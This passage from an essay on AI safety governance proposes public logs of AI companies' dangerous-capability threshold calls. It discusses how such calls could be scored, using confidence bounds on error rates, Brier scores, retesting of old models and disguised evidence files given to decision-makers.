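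Each company should keep a public log of its calls, as Decision Desk HQ does for its retractions. Each entry should list the exact version of the model, the threshold, the date, the status, the estimated probability of a crossing and the safeguards in place. The company should add new entries without deleting old ones. The log should include internal models, under code names if necessary, because the prototype shows how completely a model can be missing from the public record.

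### Scoring a record of calls

With such a log, outsiders could start to judge how good a company's calls are, although there will never be many calls to judge. If a company had ruled out 20 crossings and been right every time, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 2 percent, it would need 149 such calls without an error. At ten calls a year, that would take about 15 years, and by then the company would have replaced its models, tests and staff many times.

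In practice nobody will know how many of the 20 were right, because a company never gets the equivalent of a final vote count. A successful attack can show that a company missed a crossing, but nothing can confirm that a model lacks an ability, so the errors that come to light will be few and unrepresentative.

A company can still score predictions that have an answer. Before an outside evaluator starts work, the company could state the probability that the evaluator will break into a particular target. It could also predict how much a model's score will rise over the next six months, something Anthropic's 2025 policy already required the company to forecast informally. A standard way to grade predictions about whether an event will happen is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.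 A prediction of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A company that averages above 0.25 when predicting its own test results doesn't deserve much trust when it estimates the chance of a crossing.

A company could also check its earlier calls by retesting each old model a year later with the best prompts and tools then available. If three of 20 cleared models now exceeded their marks, the original tests had underestimated at least those three. The testers would have to have the models attack software from the time of the first call, because a product that was well defended in 2026 may be easy to attack in 2027.

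Someone could also test the people who decide by giving them disguised evidence files, some from models known to have the dangerous ability, and counting how many of those they wrongly clear. If they cleared two of ten such files, their estimated miss rate would be 20 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Even a rough figure would be useful, since no company has published one.

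None of these scores should count a correction as a failure in itself, or companies will stop making corrections. Outsiders could instead count the days between an event that should reopen a call and the change in the call's status. A company could keep that number low by not looking for such events, so the log should also show who found each one. If outsiders nearly always find them first, the company is not checking its own calls.
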